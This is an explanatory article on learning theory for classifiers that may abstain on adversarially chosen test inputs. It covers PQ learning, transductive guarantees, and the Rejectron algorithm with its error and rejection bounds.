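# Classifiers that may abstain: learning guarantees against arbitrary adversarial test inputs

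## Why ordinary guarantees fail when an adversary chooses the inputs

A selective classifier is a program that labels some of the inputs it receives and abstains on the rest. Engineers have known since the 1950s that abstaining can keep machines from guessing at smudged or ambiguous inputs. More recent work in learning theory considers a harder case, in which an adversary who knows how the classifier works chooses inputs to make it err. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general guarantees for this case. Before that, none existed even for very simple families of classifiers, such as intervals on a line. The ordinary guarantee fails here because an adversary invalidates one step of its proof.

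### The guarantee when training and test inputs share a distribution

In binary classification, a target function f assigns each input x in a set X (images, lung scans, messages) its correct label, 0 or 1. A learner receives n training inputs with their labels and returns a classifier h, its guess at f. The training inputs are drawn independently from a training distribution P. The inputs h must later classify come from a test distribution Q, and the usual textbook assumption is that Q and P are the same.

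Without some restriction on f, the labels seen so far would carry no information about the label of any other input. Learning theorists therefore fix a concept class C, a known family of candidate classifiers, and in the simplest setting, called realizable, they assume that f belongs to it. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". Weight alone gives an interval on the line, and adding height gives a rectangle in the plane, with points inside labeled 1 and points outside labeled 0.

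The VC dimension d of a class C measures its richness. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2. An interval can contain both of two given points, neither, or either one alone, which gives all four labellings, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have d = 4, and half-spaces in D dimensions have d = D + 1. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, and Blumer and colleagues proved that for such a class no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution and every target.

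When d is finite, C can be learned with an empirical risk minimizer (ERM), which is any procedure that returns a classifier in C with the fewest errors on the training data. In the realizable setting, this classifier makes no training errors. Blumer and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on fresh inputs from P is at most ε once the number of training examples reaches the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε), with logarithms to base 2. For intervals, with ε and δ both at 1%, this is about 16,600 examples. Equivalently, n examples reduce the error to roughly d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a majority vote of three classifiers, each consistent with its own third of the data, avoids this factor and achieves the best possible rate.

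A direct argument for intervals needs far fewer examples and shows where the guarantee comes from. The learner returns the shortest interval that contains every training input with label 1. It can err only near the two ends of the true interval, beyond the outermost of these inputs. At each end, we can mark off a strip that an input from P hits with probability ε/2. If at least one training input lands in each strip, the total error stays below ε. A given strip is still empty after n examples with probability (1 − ε/2)^n, so (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples suffice, or about 1,060 for the same ε = 1% and δ = 1%.

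P determines both how much a strip matters at test time and how likely a training input is to land there. So if the training data missed a region, the test data will, with high probability, mostly miss it too. The proof fails if the training and test inputs don't come from the same distribution.

### Inputs from somewhere else

Covariate shift means that Q differs from P while f stays the same. It can happen without an adversary. For example, a system trained before 2019 to flag abnormal lung scans had no COVID-19 cases in its training data and may miss them. An adversary can also cause it deliberately, as when spammers keep producing variants of explicit images to get past a filter.

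A common fix is to assume that the shift is bounded, meaning that Q(x) is at most M times P(x) for every input x. Any set of inputs is then at most M times as likely under Q as under P, so with M = 10, a classifier with 1% error in training conditions has at most 10% error in testing. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that buys a new scanner but poor for a spammer, who has every reason to send messages of kinds missing from the training data. Without such a bound, P and Q need not overlap at all, and ordinary learning is impossible in general, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*.

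Much of the research on adversarial inputs assumes that the attacker takes a genuine input and changes it slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The aim is a classifier whose answer stays the same under all such changes. These guarantees cover only inputs close to genuine ones, and real attackers often make larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yuan and others of explicit images that spammers had used, which had conspicuous distortions such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. They also note that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the proposed detectors of adversarial inputs that they examined. From here on, the adversary may submit any element of X.

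A classifier that must always answer has no defence against such an adversary. Suppose P is concentrated on a single point, so that every man in the training data weighs 170 pounds and has label 1, while every man in the test data weighs 180. The intervals from 160 to 175 and from 160 to 185 both fit the training data, but they give 180 different labels. Whichever label the classifier chooses, it is wrong on every test input if the other interval is the target. Choosing by coin toss would still be wrong about half the time. Knowing Q does not help the learner, because Q gives the test weights but not their labels.

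So the learner must be allowed to abstain. A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs. It predicts h(x) when x is in S and abstains otherwise. Abstaining on an input, also called rejecting it, doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the input. An error is now an input in S on which h(x) differs from f(x).

### Abstaining before the test inputs arrive

Being allowed to abstain doesn't protect a learner that must choose S before seeing the test inputs. Suppose an image filter errs on one ordinary image in a thousand. A spammer needs to find only one explicit image that the filter passes, and can then send ten thousand copies, which drives the error rate on the test set towards 100%. More training data makes such a mistake harder to find but doesn't prevent the copying. Abstaining outside a fixed S doesn't stop this attack either, because the spammer can look for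 a mistake inside S. Goldwasser and colleagues built a test set of this kind from handwritten letters. They trained a classifier, found test letters that it misclassified, and repeated those many times in the test set. The same problem could arise unintentionally with the lung scans, if many new cases resemble one another and each looks normal by itself.

A fixed S withstands repetition only if it contains no mistakes. The oldest work on abstention, Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), treated the reading of printed characters corrupted by worn type and noisy devices as a problem in statistical decision theory. One of its criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. That error rate is an average over a fixed distribution of inputs. A system that minimizes it still makes some errors on the characters it accepts, and an adversary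 could repeat those.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) required a learner that never misclassifies any input but may answer "I don't know". They wanted to teach a machine a complicated concept one subconcept at a time, and a mistake in an early subconcept would have spoiled the later ones. They were not concerned with adversarial inputs. Since a program that always answers "I don't know" never makes a mistake, they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution. Their method keeps a list of all the candidate rules that agree with the labels so far (the version space) and answers only when they all agree. The correct rule is always on the list, so a unanimous answer is always right.

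This would solve the adversarial problem if it were practical. A classifier that is right whenever it answers makes no errors on any test set, so an adversary can only make it abstain. P affects only how often it abstains on ordinary inputs.

For intervals, the learner rarely has to abstain on inputs from P if the training data contains at least one input with label 1. The intervals consistent with the training data disagree only in the two gaps between the outermost 1s and the nearest 0s beyond them, and for a smooth P each gap has probability of order 1/n. By abstaining in these gaps, the learner makes zero errors without seeing the test inputs in advance.

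Suppose that all n training labels are 0. In ordinary learning, the learner can predict 0 everywhere with little risk, since a positive interval that P hits with probability 1% would escape 1,000 training inputs with a probability of about 0.004%. The same data helps little against an adversary, because a short positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, or beyond the outermost ones. If the learner predicts 0 at some point in a gap, the target may be a small interval around that point, and if it predicts 1 there, the target may be 0 everywhere. Tolerating a small error rate does not help, since Q can put all its weight on that point. A learner that never sees the test inputs must therefore abstain everywhere except at the training inputs. If P spreads smoothly along the line, a new input from P almost never coincides with a training input, so the learner abstains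 on practically all ordinary inputs too.

All-negative training data is also realistic. A detector of illegal images may have to be trained without any illegal images, and a scanner for unknown diseases by definition has no positive examples.

Rectangles are worse, because even many examples labeled 1 may not help. Suppose half the training inputs sit at (0, 0) with label 1, and the other half are scattered along the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, with label 0. For any new point on the curve, the rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 0) and that point touches the curve nowhere else, so it fits all the training labels and gives the new point label 1. A tiny rectangle at (0, 0) also fits them, but gives the new point label 0. To avoid errors, the learner must abstain on every new point on the curve, which means half of all ordinary inputs, however many labels it collects. Kivinen's *Learning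 reliably and with one-sided error* (1995) proves that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in two or more dimensions if no errors are allowed. Ordinary learning of rectangles in the plane takes only (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or about 2,400 when ε and δ are both 1%.

This is not entirely due to a perverse choice of P. Kivinen studied uniformly distributed inputs in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions* (1990), and according to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), rectangles require exponentially many examples even in that case. Hopkins and colleagues found the same kind of growth for half-spaces. With inputs uniform on a ball in D dimensions, the number of labels grows as (1/ε)^((D+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend only on D. In twenty dimensions, halving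 the abstention rate multiplies the required number of labels by roughly 1,450, whereas halving the error rate in ordinary learning only about doubles it. Most researchers had given up the zero-error model by the early 1990s.

### Seeing the test inputs first

The remaining option is to let the learner see the unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Such a learner is called transductive. In the hidden-interval example, it can see which gaps between training inputs contain many test inputs, reject those gaps, and predict 0 elsewhere. If it rejects every gap with more than k test inputs, it makes at most k errors, because the positive interval fits inside a single gap. The learner can likewise see that the spammer's ten thousand copies are clustered together, even though no single copy looks unusual.

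Kalai and Kanade say that a learner provably must be allowed to abstain and to see unlabelled test inputs if it is to have low error on Q and few rejections on P. In exchange, the guarantee no longer requires zero error and allows a small number of errors on the test inputs the learner actually receives.

Whether the second permission is realistic depends on when decisions have to be final. A system that classifies inputs in batches already has it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that it is often useful even where each input needs an answer at once. For example, a platform can rerun its image detector each night on the day's uploads, flag the rejections for inspection, and block an image that it passed in the morning. A hospital that notices a cluster of odd scans some weeks late has still learned of a new disease. But when a decision takes effect immediately and can't be reversed, a nightly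 review comes too late to prevent an error and serves only as an audit.

Privacy sometimes forbids labeling a sample of the test inputs and training on it. For example, a messaging platform may have public messages that its staff can read and label, but it must also classify private messages that no employee may open. A program can still process the private messages without labels, which is all the second permission requires.

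## Stating the guarantee: which errors and which abstentions are counted

A learner that may abstain, and that receives the unlabelled test inputs first, can fail by answering wrongly or by abstaining too often. Goldwasser and colleagues define PQ learning, which bounds both the rate of errors on the test distribution Q and the rate of abstentions on the training distribution P.

### The PQ definition

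For a classifier h that predicts only on the set S, let

- err(Q) be the probability that an input x from Q lies in S and h(x) ≠ f(x);
- rej(P) be the probability that an input x from P lies outside S.

The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns h and S. It PQ-learns the class C, with parameters ε, δ and n, if for all distributions P and Q and every target function f in C

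Pr[ err(Q) + rej(P) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the two samples. With ε = 2% and δ = 1%, there is at most a 1% chance of drawing samples for which the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P add up to more than 2%. Both rates are measured on fresh inputs, including ones the learner has never seen. The same ε applies to every Q, so an adversary cannot weaken the guarantee by choosing an unusual Q. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the learner to run in polynomial time and to reach any ε and δ with n polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The next section covers how small ε can be for a given n.

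Later work often bounds the two rates separately. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses one parameter for the error on Q and another for the rejection rate on P, which is convenient when a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention.

The definition does not limit errors on P, so a PQ learner could in principle wrongly answer kinds of ordinary input that Q leaves out. Goldwasser and colleagues address this by mixing ordinary unlabelled inputs into the test sample in equal proportion. The error on the mixture is the average of err(P) and err(Q), so running the learner with ε/2 in place of ε keeps err(P) + err(Q) + rej(P) below ε.

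### Why rejection is measured on P

The guarantee counts abstentions on P, even though the system will run on Q, because no learner can keep both errors and abstentions low on an arbitrary Q. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, acknowledge that this condition can look counter-intuitive at first. In the earlier example of men who weigh 170 pounds in training and 180 in testing, a learner that answers with probability p is wrong with probability at least p/2 for one of the two intervals that could be the target. To keep its expected error below 1%, it must abstain on at least 98% of the test inputs.

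A bound on rej(P) is achievable and rules out a learner that always abstains. A developer can also check the bound without labels, by running the selective classifier on ordinary inputs held out from training and counting the abstentions. Checking err(Q) would require labels for test inputs.

A small rej(P) also limits rejection on Q, to the extent that Q resembles P. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the smallest probability with which we have to change a random input from P to turn it into a random input from Q. So draw x from P, and with that probability change it to get an input x′ from Q. If the classifier rejects x′, then either it also rejects x or x′ differs from x. Hence

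rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + TV(P, Q).

This inequality can be far too pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels mushrooms as edible or not. It is trained on 100 equally common species and tested on ten equally common species, of which nine appeared in training and one is new. The total variation distance is 0.91, mostly because each of the nine old species is ten times as common in testing as in training. If the classifier rejects 1% of P, the inequality guarantees only that it rejects at most 92% of Q.

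A second bound handles such cases by considering only inputs that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P. To find how often the classifier rejects such an input from Q, we add up Q(x) over all the rejected ones. Each term is at most Λ·P(x), and the P(x) add up to at most rej(P), so

Pr[ x ∉ S and Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) ] ≤ Λ·rej(P), for x from Q.

For the mushrooms, Λ = 10. Rejections of the nine old species make up at most 10% of the test inputs, and the new species adds at most another 10%, so rejections total at most 20% instead of 92%.

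The second bound also shows how unevenly rejections may fall. If one group of users sends 2% of the ordinary traffic, an input can be up to 50 times as likely within the group as in P overall, so a 1% rejection rate on P could mean rejecting half of everything the group sends. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unevenly distributed rejections can themselves do harm, and they advise against PQ learning where the remedy is to collect more representative training data.

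### The transductive version

In the PQ definition, test inputs are drawn independently from one distribution Q, which the adversary chooses without knowing the training sample. A real attacker may have a copy of the trained classifier and may choose each input based on the others. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second version without Q, which has four steps.

1. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and commits to h.
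2. Nature draws n real test inputs z₁, …, zₙ from P.
3. A white-box adversary, who knows the training data, h, f, the real test inputs and the learner's code, replaces any number of the real inputs with arbitrary elements of X. The result is z′₁, …, z′ₙ.
4. The learner sees z′₁, …, z′ₙ without labels, and without knowing which ones the adversary altered, and chooses S.

The error rate err(z′) is now the fraction of the n submitted inputs that lie in S and h misclassifies, where f gives the correct label even for altered inputs. The rejection rate rej(z) is the fraction of the n real inputs, as they were before the attack, that lie outside S. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the real test inputs, both rates are at most ε for every z′ the adversary could submit.

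A false rejection is an abstention on an input that the adversary did not alter, meaning that z′ᵢ = zᵢ and zᵢ lies outside S. Every false rejection also counts towards rej(z), so there are at most εn of them, however many other inputs the adversary altered. Abstaining on an altered input is never a false rejection, even if the change was trivial and h would have classified the input correctly. The total rejection rate on the submitted inputs is at most rej(z) plus the fraction of inputs altered, and this fraction replaces the total variation distance.

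| | PQ version | Transductive version |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses | the distribution Q | the n test inputs themselves |
| It knows beforehand | P, f and the learning algorithm | all of these, the training data, h and the real test inputs |
| The learner sees | n labelled inputs from P, n unlabelled inputs from Q | n labelled inputs from P, then the n submitted inputs without labels |
| The learner commits to h | after the adversary's choice | before the adversary's choice |
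| The learner commits to S | after the adversary's choice | after the adversary's choice |
| Errors count on | fresh inputs from Q | the n submitted inputs |
| Rejections count on | fresh inputs from P | the n real inputs before alteration |

One conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that an adversary who can see h should also be able to see S and pick inputs inside it. In the transductive version, the adversary can't see S before submitting the inputs, because the learner computes S from them. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can still work out which S would follow from any test set it considers. The guarantee covers this case because it holds for all test sets at once.

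The objection does apply to inputs that arrive later. If a system keeps the same S for a week, an attacker has a week to find and repeat a mistake inside S. The learner must therefore choose S again for each new batch.

### An example with 5% adversarial traffic

Suppose a selective classifier receives 100,000 test inputs in a day, of which 95% are ordinary traffic from P and 5% come from an adversary. The classifier has rej(P) = 1% and err(Q) of at most 1%.

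The classifier rejects about 950 of the 95,000 ordinary inputs. It may reject any number of the 5,000 adversarial ones, so the total is at most about 5,950, or 5.95%. The total variation distance is at most 5%, so the first inequality gives nearly the same figure, 6%. If the adversary sent half of the traffic instead, total rejections could reach 50.5%. The guarantee does not limit total rejections, and a later section discusses the people who have to handle the rejected inputs.

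The error bound allows about 1,000 wrong answers a day, all of which may be on adversarial inputs, so up to 20% of the attacks may succeed. An adversary who supplies less than 1% of the traffic could succeed every time without violating the bound. In general, if a fraction a of the inputs is adversarial, the bound guarantees only that the attack success rate is at most err(Q)/a. An ε that looks small may therefore be much too large when attacks are rare but serious. For example, a developer who wants at most 1% of attacks to succeed when a = 5% needs err(Q) to be at most 0.05%.

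### Errors among all inputs and errors among answers

Both versions count errors as a fraction of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. Someone who receives an answer will want to know how often the answers are wrong, which is

err(Q) / (1 − rej(Q)).

In the example above, this is at most 1.06%, hardly more than err(Q). But suppose a classifier rejects 9,800 of 10,000 test inputs and gets 100 of the other 200 wrong. Its error rate in the PQ sense is still 1%, although half of its answers are wrong. If it answered only 100 inputs, it could get all of them wrong and have the same error rate.

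An advantage of defining err(Q) this way is that rejecting one more input can never raise it. That rejection can raise the error rate among answers if the classifier would have been right on the input. Counting rejections takes no labels, so a developer can measure rej(Q) on the test inputs and convert the bound on err(Q) into a bound on the error rate among answers. If the classifier answers only 2% of the test inputs, keeping that rate to at most 1% requires an err(Q) of at most 0.02%.

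The literature does not describe the error rate consistently. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe their condition as a bound on the error "on accepted test points", but their formula counts errors over all test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues plot errors among the answered inputs in their experiments, unlike in their theorems, and Montasser (2023) does the same in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. For SelectiveNet, an existing neural network with a reject option, Goldwasser and colleagues reported a rejection rate of 24.04% and an error rate of 76.78% on their adversarial letters. These add up to more than 100%, so the error rate must be a share of the answered inputs.

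### Reading a claimed guarantee

Five questions are worth asking of any guarantee of this kind.

1. Does the same rule label the training and test inputs? Everything above assumes that it does. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for illegal images, because US law defines them by the image alone, but f changes if the law does.

2. Does some classifier in C label everything correctly? If not, the bound can weaken quickly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the classifier in C with the lowest sum of training and test error. They bound err(Q) by its test error, plus ε, plus its training error and the lowest training error in C, both divided by the permitted rejection rate on P. If all three of these errors are 0.1% and the permitted rejection rate is 1%, the bound is 20.1% plus ε.

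3. Which test inputs does the learner see before it chooses S? A guarantee that doesn't need any must rest on some other assumption. Goel and colleagues describe such a learner for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, but it relies on P being a standard Gaussian distribution.

4. What does the adversary know, and when must it commit? Knowing h is different from knowing the training data or the real test inputs, and a bound for one batch does not cover inputs chosen after the learner has published S.

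5. What exactly does the guarantee charge for? Errors may be a fraction of all inputs or of answers, and rejections may count on P, on Q or only on unaltered inputs. Kalai and Kanade instead charge a fixed price for each abstention. In TDS learning, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare with PQ learning, the learner may refuse the whole test set, and must accept it only when P and Q are the same.

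## Abstaining where consistent classifiers disagree: the Rejectron algorithm

Rivest and Sloan's learner abstains wherever any two classifiers in the version space disagree, which can be almost everywhere for rectangles or half-spaces. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve both versions of the guarantee with Rejectron, an algorithm that abstains only where such disagreements could lead to errors on many of the test inputs the learner has received.

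### The algorithm

The learner has n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and an error limit ε, which the developer chooses. It proceeds as follows.

1. Run ERM on the labelled training data to get h, and let S be the whole input set X.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
3. If c and h disagree on at most εn of these test inputs, stop and return h and S.
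4. Otherwise, remove from S every input in X on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 removes a whole region, including inputs that nobody has submitted yet, so the learner can also apply S to later inputs. It only needs to store h and the classifier c from each round, and it predicts on a new input only if they all agree.

Each pass through step 4 removes more than εn of the n test inputs from S, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes. With ε = 1%, for example, there are at most 99.

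Step 2 asks for the best of possibly infinitely many classifiers, but a single call to ERM finds it. We give ERM an artificial dataset. It contains n + 1 copies of every training input x, each with the label h(x), and one copy of every test input in S, with the opposite label, 1 − h(x). On this dataset, the number of errors that a classifier c makes is

(n + 1) × (number of training inputs on which c and h disagree) + (number of test inputs in S on which c and h agree).

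Disagreeing with h on even one training input costs n + 1 errors, which is more than c could save on all the test inputs together. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on all the training inputs and, subject to that, disagrees with h on as many test inputs as possible. (Noisy labels call for fewer copies, as a later section explains.)

With n = 100,000, the copies add up to ten billion rows. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, count this among the obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. They instead keep one copy of each training input and give each of m test inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1), so all the test inputs together weigh less than one training input.

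### A run on intervals

Take the hidden-interval problem again, with 1,000 training inputs, all labeled 0, and ε = 0.1. The training inputs divide the line into 1,001 gaps, counting the two outer ones. An adversary puts 300 of the 1,000 test inputs into one gap. The other 700 are ordinary inputs, and no other gap holds more than ten of them.

ERM returns a classifier h with no training errors. Suppose h is the empty interval, which predicts 0 everywhere. Any other interval that agrees with h on the training inputs must then fit inside a single gap.

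In the first round, the artificial dataset has 1,001,000 rows with label 0, from the training inputs, and 1,000 rows with label 1, from the test inputs. The empty interval gets all 1,000 test rows wrong, while an interval around the 300 packed inputs gets 700 wrong. Stretching this interval to include the nearest training input would add 1,001 errors and could correct at most 700. So ERM returns an interval c around the packed inputs and inside their gap. Because c disagrees with h on 300 test inputs, more than the permitted 100, the learner removes this interval from S.

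In the second round, 700 test inputs remain in S, and the best interval disagrees with h on only ten of them, so the algorithm stops. The selective classifier abstains on one interval inside one gap and predicts 0 everywhere else. This is the first section's rule of rejecting every gap that holds more than k test inputs, with k = 100. Rejectron produces it without any instructions specific to intervals.

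The learner has avoided 300 errors if the target is an interval around the packed inputs, and it makes at most ten errors if the target lies in another gap. A more careful adversary would have put only 100 test inputs in the crowded gap. Rejectron would have accepted them all and could have misclassified every one, which is the 10% error rate that ε permits.

The learner rejects few ordinary inputs. For a smooth P, the 1,001 gaps have an average probability of 0.1%, and the widest has a probability of about 0.75%. An adversary could make the learner reject more gaps, but each rejected gap needs more than 100 test inputs, so the learner can reject at most nine. The nine widest gaps together have a probability of about 5%.

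### Why the errors are few

The error bound holds because the target f is one of the classifiers that step 2 considers. It belongs to C, and it agrees with h on every training input because h makes no training errors. When the algorithm stops, no such classifier, including f, disagrees with h on more than εn of the test inputs in S. Since h errs exactly where it disagrees with f, it makes at most εn errors on S, and the learner doesn't need to identify f to guarantee this.

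This argument uses no probability, and it holds for every training set and test set, however small, as long as f is in C and ERM returns the best classifier. With ε = 0, the learner makes no errors on the test inputs and rejects every test input on which classifiers in the version space disagree, as Rivest and Sloan's learner would.

### Why the rejections of ordinary inputs are few

Rejectron never rejects training inputs, because every c it uses agrees with h on all of them. Since the training inputs and the real test inputs both come from P, we would expect a region with no training inputs to contain few real test inputs. The difficulty is that the adversary, who has seen both samples, can influence which region Rejectron rejects.

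Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this by counting the possible regions. We can draw the n training inputs and n real test inputs by drawing 2n inputs from P and splitting them at random. If a fixed region contains s of the 2n inputs, the chance that all s become test inputs is at most 2^(−s), since the first does so with probability 1/2 and each later one with a smaller probability, given that the earlier ones did. So the chance that a fixed region contains no training inputs but at least a fraction r of the real test inputs is at most 2^(−rn).

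We now multiply this by the number of regions that Rejectron could reject. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways. The rejected region depends on h and on at most 1/ε other classifiers, which makes at most 2/ε classifiers in all. There are therefore at most (2n)^(2d/ε) regions that differ on these 2n inputs. The product of this number and 2^(−rn) equals δ when

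r = (1/n) · [ (2d/ε) · log(2n) + log(1/δ) ],

with logarithms to base 2. Knowing the data and the algorithm doesn't help the adversary to get past this bound, because the count includes every region that any choice of test inputs could lead to.

### The theorems and what they permit

In the transductive version, the two arguments give the following result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the real test inputs z, every test set z′ that the adversary could submit satisfies

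err(z′) ≤ ε and rej(z) ≤ (1/n) · [ (2d/ε) · log(2n) + log(1/δ) ].

Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound on rejections is d/(nε), so halving the permitted error rate ε doubles the bound. If the developer sets ε to √((2d/n) log(2n)) + (1/n) log(1/δ), the error and rejection rates are both at most ε.

For PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err(Q) is at most 2ε and rej(P) is at most ε. The constants are larger because these rates refer to inputs the learner has not seen.

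Both theorems still hold if the adversary adds correctly labeled training inputs. These inputs can only shrink the version space, and f remains in it. The number of copies of each training input in the artificial dataset must then exceed the size of the enlarged training set.

The next table applies the transductive bound to a class with d = 10, such as half-spaces in nine dimensions, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

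| Permitted error ε | Bound on rejections of real test inputs | Largest possible number of rejection rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.2% | 99 |
| 2% | 17.6% | 49 |
| 5% | 7.0% | 19 |
| 5.94% | 5.93% | 16 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 9 |
| 20% | 1.8% | 4 |

With the same d, n and δ, the PQ theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 19.9% and a rejection rate of at most 9.9%.

These are weak guarantees for such a simple class and so much data. Bringing both transductive bounds down to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled training inputs and as many test inputs. For ordinary learning, the formula of Blumer and colleagues requires about 83,000 training inputs for 1% error. The developer in the previous section needed an error rate of 0.05% to stop rare attacks. At that error rate, 100,000 inputs give a useless bound on rejections, above 100%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 20 million training inputs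 and as many test inputs.

The actual rejection rate can be far lower than the bound. For the interval run with δ = 0.05, the bound is 44% of the real test inputs, although even the nine widest gaps contain only about 5% of P. The bound on transductive errors doesn't depend on n. A developer can therefore set ε to the error rate the application can tolerate, run Rejectron, and measure the rejection rate on ordinary inputs held out from training.

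### Why no algorithm can do much better

Rejectron reduces errors and rejections to about √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning reduces the error to about d/n. Halving Rejectron's errors and rejections therefore takes four times as many inputs, rather than twice as many. No algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general.

The hidden-interval problem suggests why. Suppose the adversary spreads 1,000 test inputs evenly over 32 of the 1,001 gaps, about 31 in each, and the target interval may lie in any one of these gaps or be empty. The learner can predict 0 in all 32 gaps and risk 31 errors, or 3.1%, or it can reject all 32 and give up about 3.2% of ordinary inputs. If the adversary used fewer gaps, rejecting them would give up fewer ordinary inputs. If it used more, each gap would hold fewer test inputs, so predicting 0 would risk fewer errors. The worst case is near √n gaps, where the learner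 either risks an error rate of about 1/√n or rejects about that fraction of ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound for every VC dimension d, using whole numbers as inputs. Each classifier in their class assigns label 1 to exactly d numbers. P is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform on the first √(8dn) of them. The d numbers with label 1 are chosen at random from the range of Q.

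With d = 10 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 numbers and Q covers the first 2,828, of which ten have label 1. Each number has at most a one-in-eight chance of appearing in the training data. So with probability at least 1/2, at least half of Q's numbers are missing from the training data, including at least five of the ten with label 1. The learner cannot tell these unseen numbers apart. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least 0.18% of P. If it predicts 0 on them all, it errs on at least 0.18% of Q, and predicting 1 is far worse. The expected sum of the two rates is therefore at least 0.09%. In general, the expected sum for any learner is at least a constant times √(d/n). More unlabelled test inputs would not help, because Q is the same whatever the target is, so we can assume the learner already knows Q.

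In the transductive version, the number of test inputs does matter. For n training inputs and m test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(d/min(m, n)). Their adversary picks about √(dm) real test inputs that have label 0 and don't appear in the training data. It mixes them with about d/2 unseen inputs that have label 1, and repeats each of these inputs equally often. A learner that rejects them all rejects about a √(d/m) fraction of the real test inputs, and one that predicts 0 on them all has an error rate of the same order.

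For example, if a platform chooses S once a night and has ten million labelled images but only 1,000 uploads a night, the guarantee can't be better than order √(d/1,000) in the worst case. Collecting uploads for a week before choosing S would improve the guarantee but delay the decisions.

The guarantees that Goldwasser and colleagues prove improve with n at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The conference's meta-review calls them optimal, but the constants leave a wide gap. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the PQ theorem limits the sum of the error and rejection rates to 29.8%, more than 300 times the proven minimum of 0.09%. Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) rate by assigning a fixed loss to each abstention, as the next section explains.

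### Choosing where to abstain without labels

A more obvious approach is to reject inputs that are much more common in testing than in training, which would work well if the learner knew P and Q. If it rejects every input that is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P, the rejected inputs make up less than ε of P. On the accepted inputs, the error rate of h under Q is at most 1/ε times its error rate under P. So if ε = 1% and h errs on 0.01% of P, the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both at most 1%. Ordinary learning gives h an error rate of about d/n on P, and the best choice of ε then makes both rates about √(d/n). Rejectron does equally well, up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing P or Q.

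Estimating P and Q from samples is infeasible in general. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even telling whether P and Q are identical or share no inputs takes at least about √|X| samples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For 28 by 28 pixel grey images with 256 levels of brightness, √|X| is more than 10^900. Rejectron needs far fewer samples because it looks only for differences between training and test inputs that show up as a disagreement between two classifiers in C.

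URejectron, the unsupervised variant, looks for such differences without labels. In each round, it finds two classifiers c and c′ in C that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. It removes from S every input on which they disagree, and stops when the best pair disagrees on at most εn accepted test inputs. The error bound holds because h and f also agree on all the training inputs. In the transductive version, the bound on rejections is the same as for Rejectron. Since S doesn't depend on the labels, the same S works for every target in C, and the developer can train h separately. Goldwasser and colleagues also recommend URejectron for problems with more than two labels.

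URejectron ignores the labels, which can cause needless rejections. Suppose the training data includes men who weigh 170 and 171 pounds, both with label 1. Every interval that fits these labels contains every weight between them, so Rejectron never abstains there. URejectron does abstain there if enough test inputs fall between the two weights, because the empty interval and a short interval between 170 and 171 agree on all the training inputs, even though neither fits the labels.

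URejectron also needs a stronger form of ERM, which must find the best classifier in a larger class. This class has one classifier for each pair c, c′ in C, which assigns label 1 wherever c and c′ disagree. The artificial dataset now gives label 0 to the training inputs, again with n + 1 copies of each, and label 1 to the accepted test inputs, so URejectron in effect trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs.

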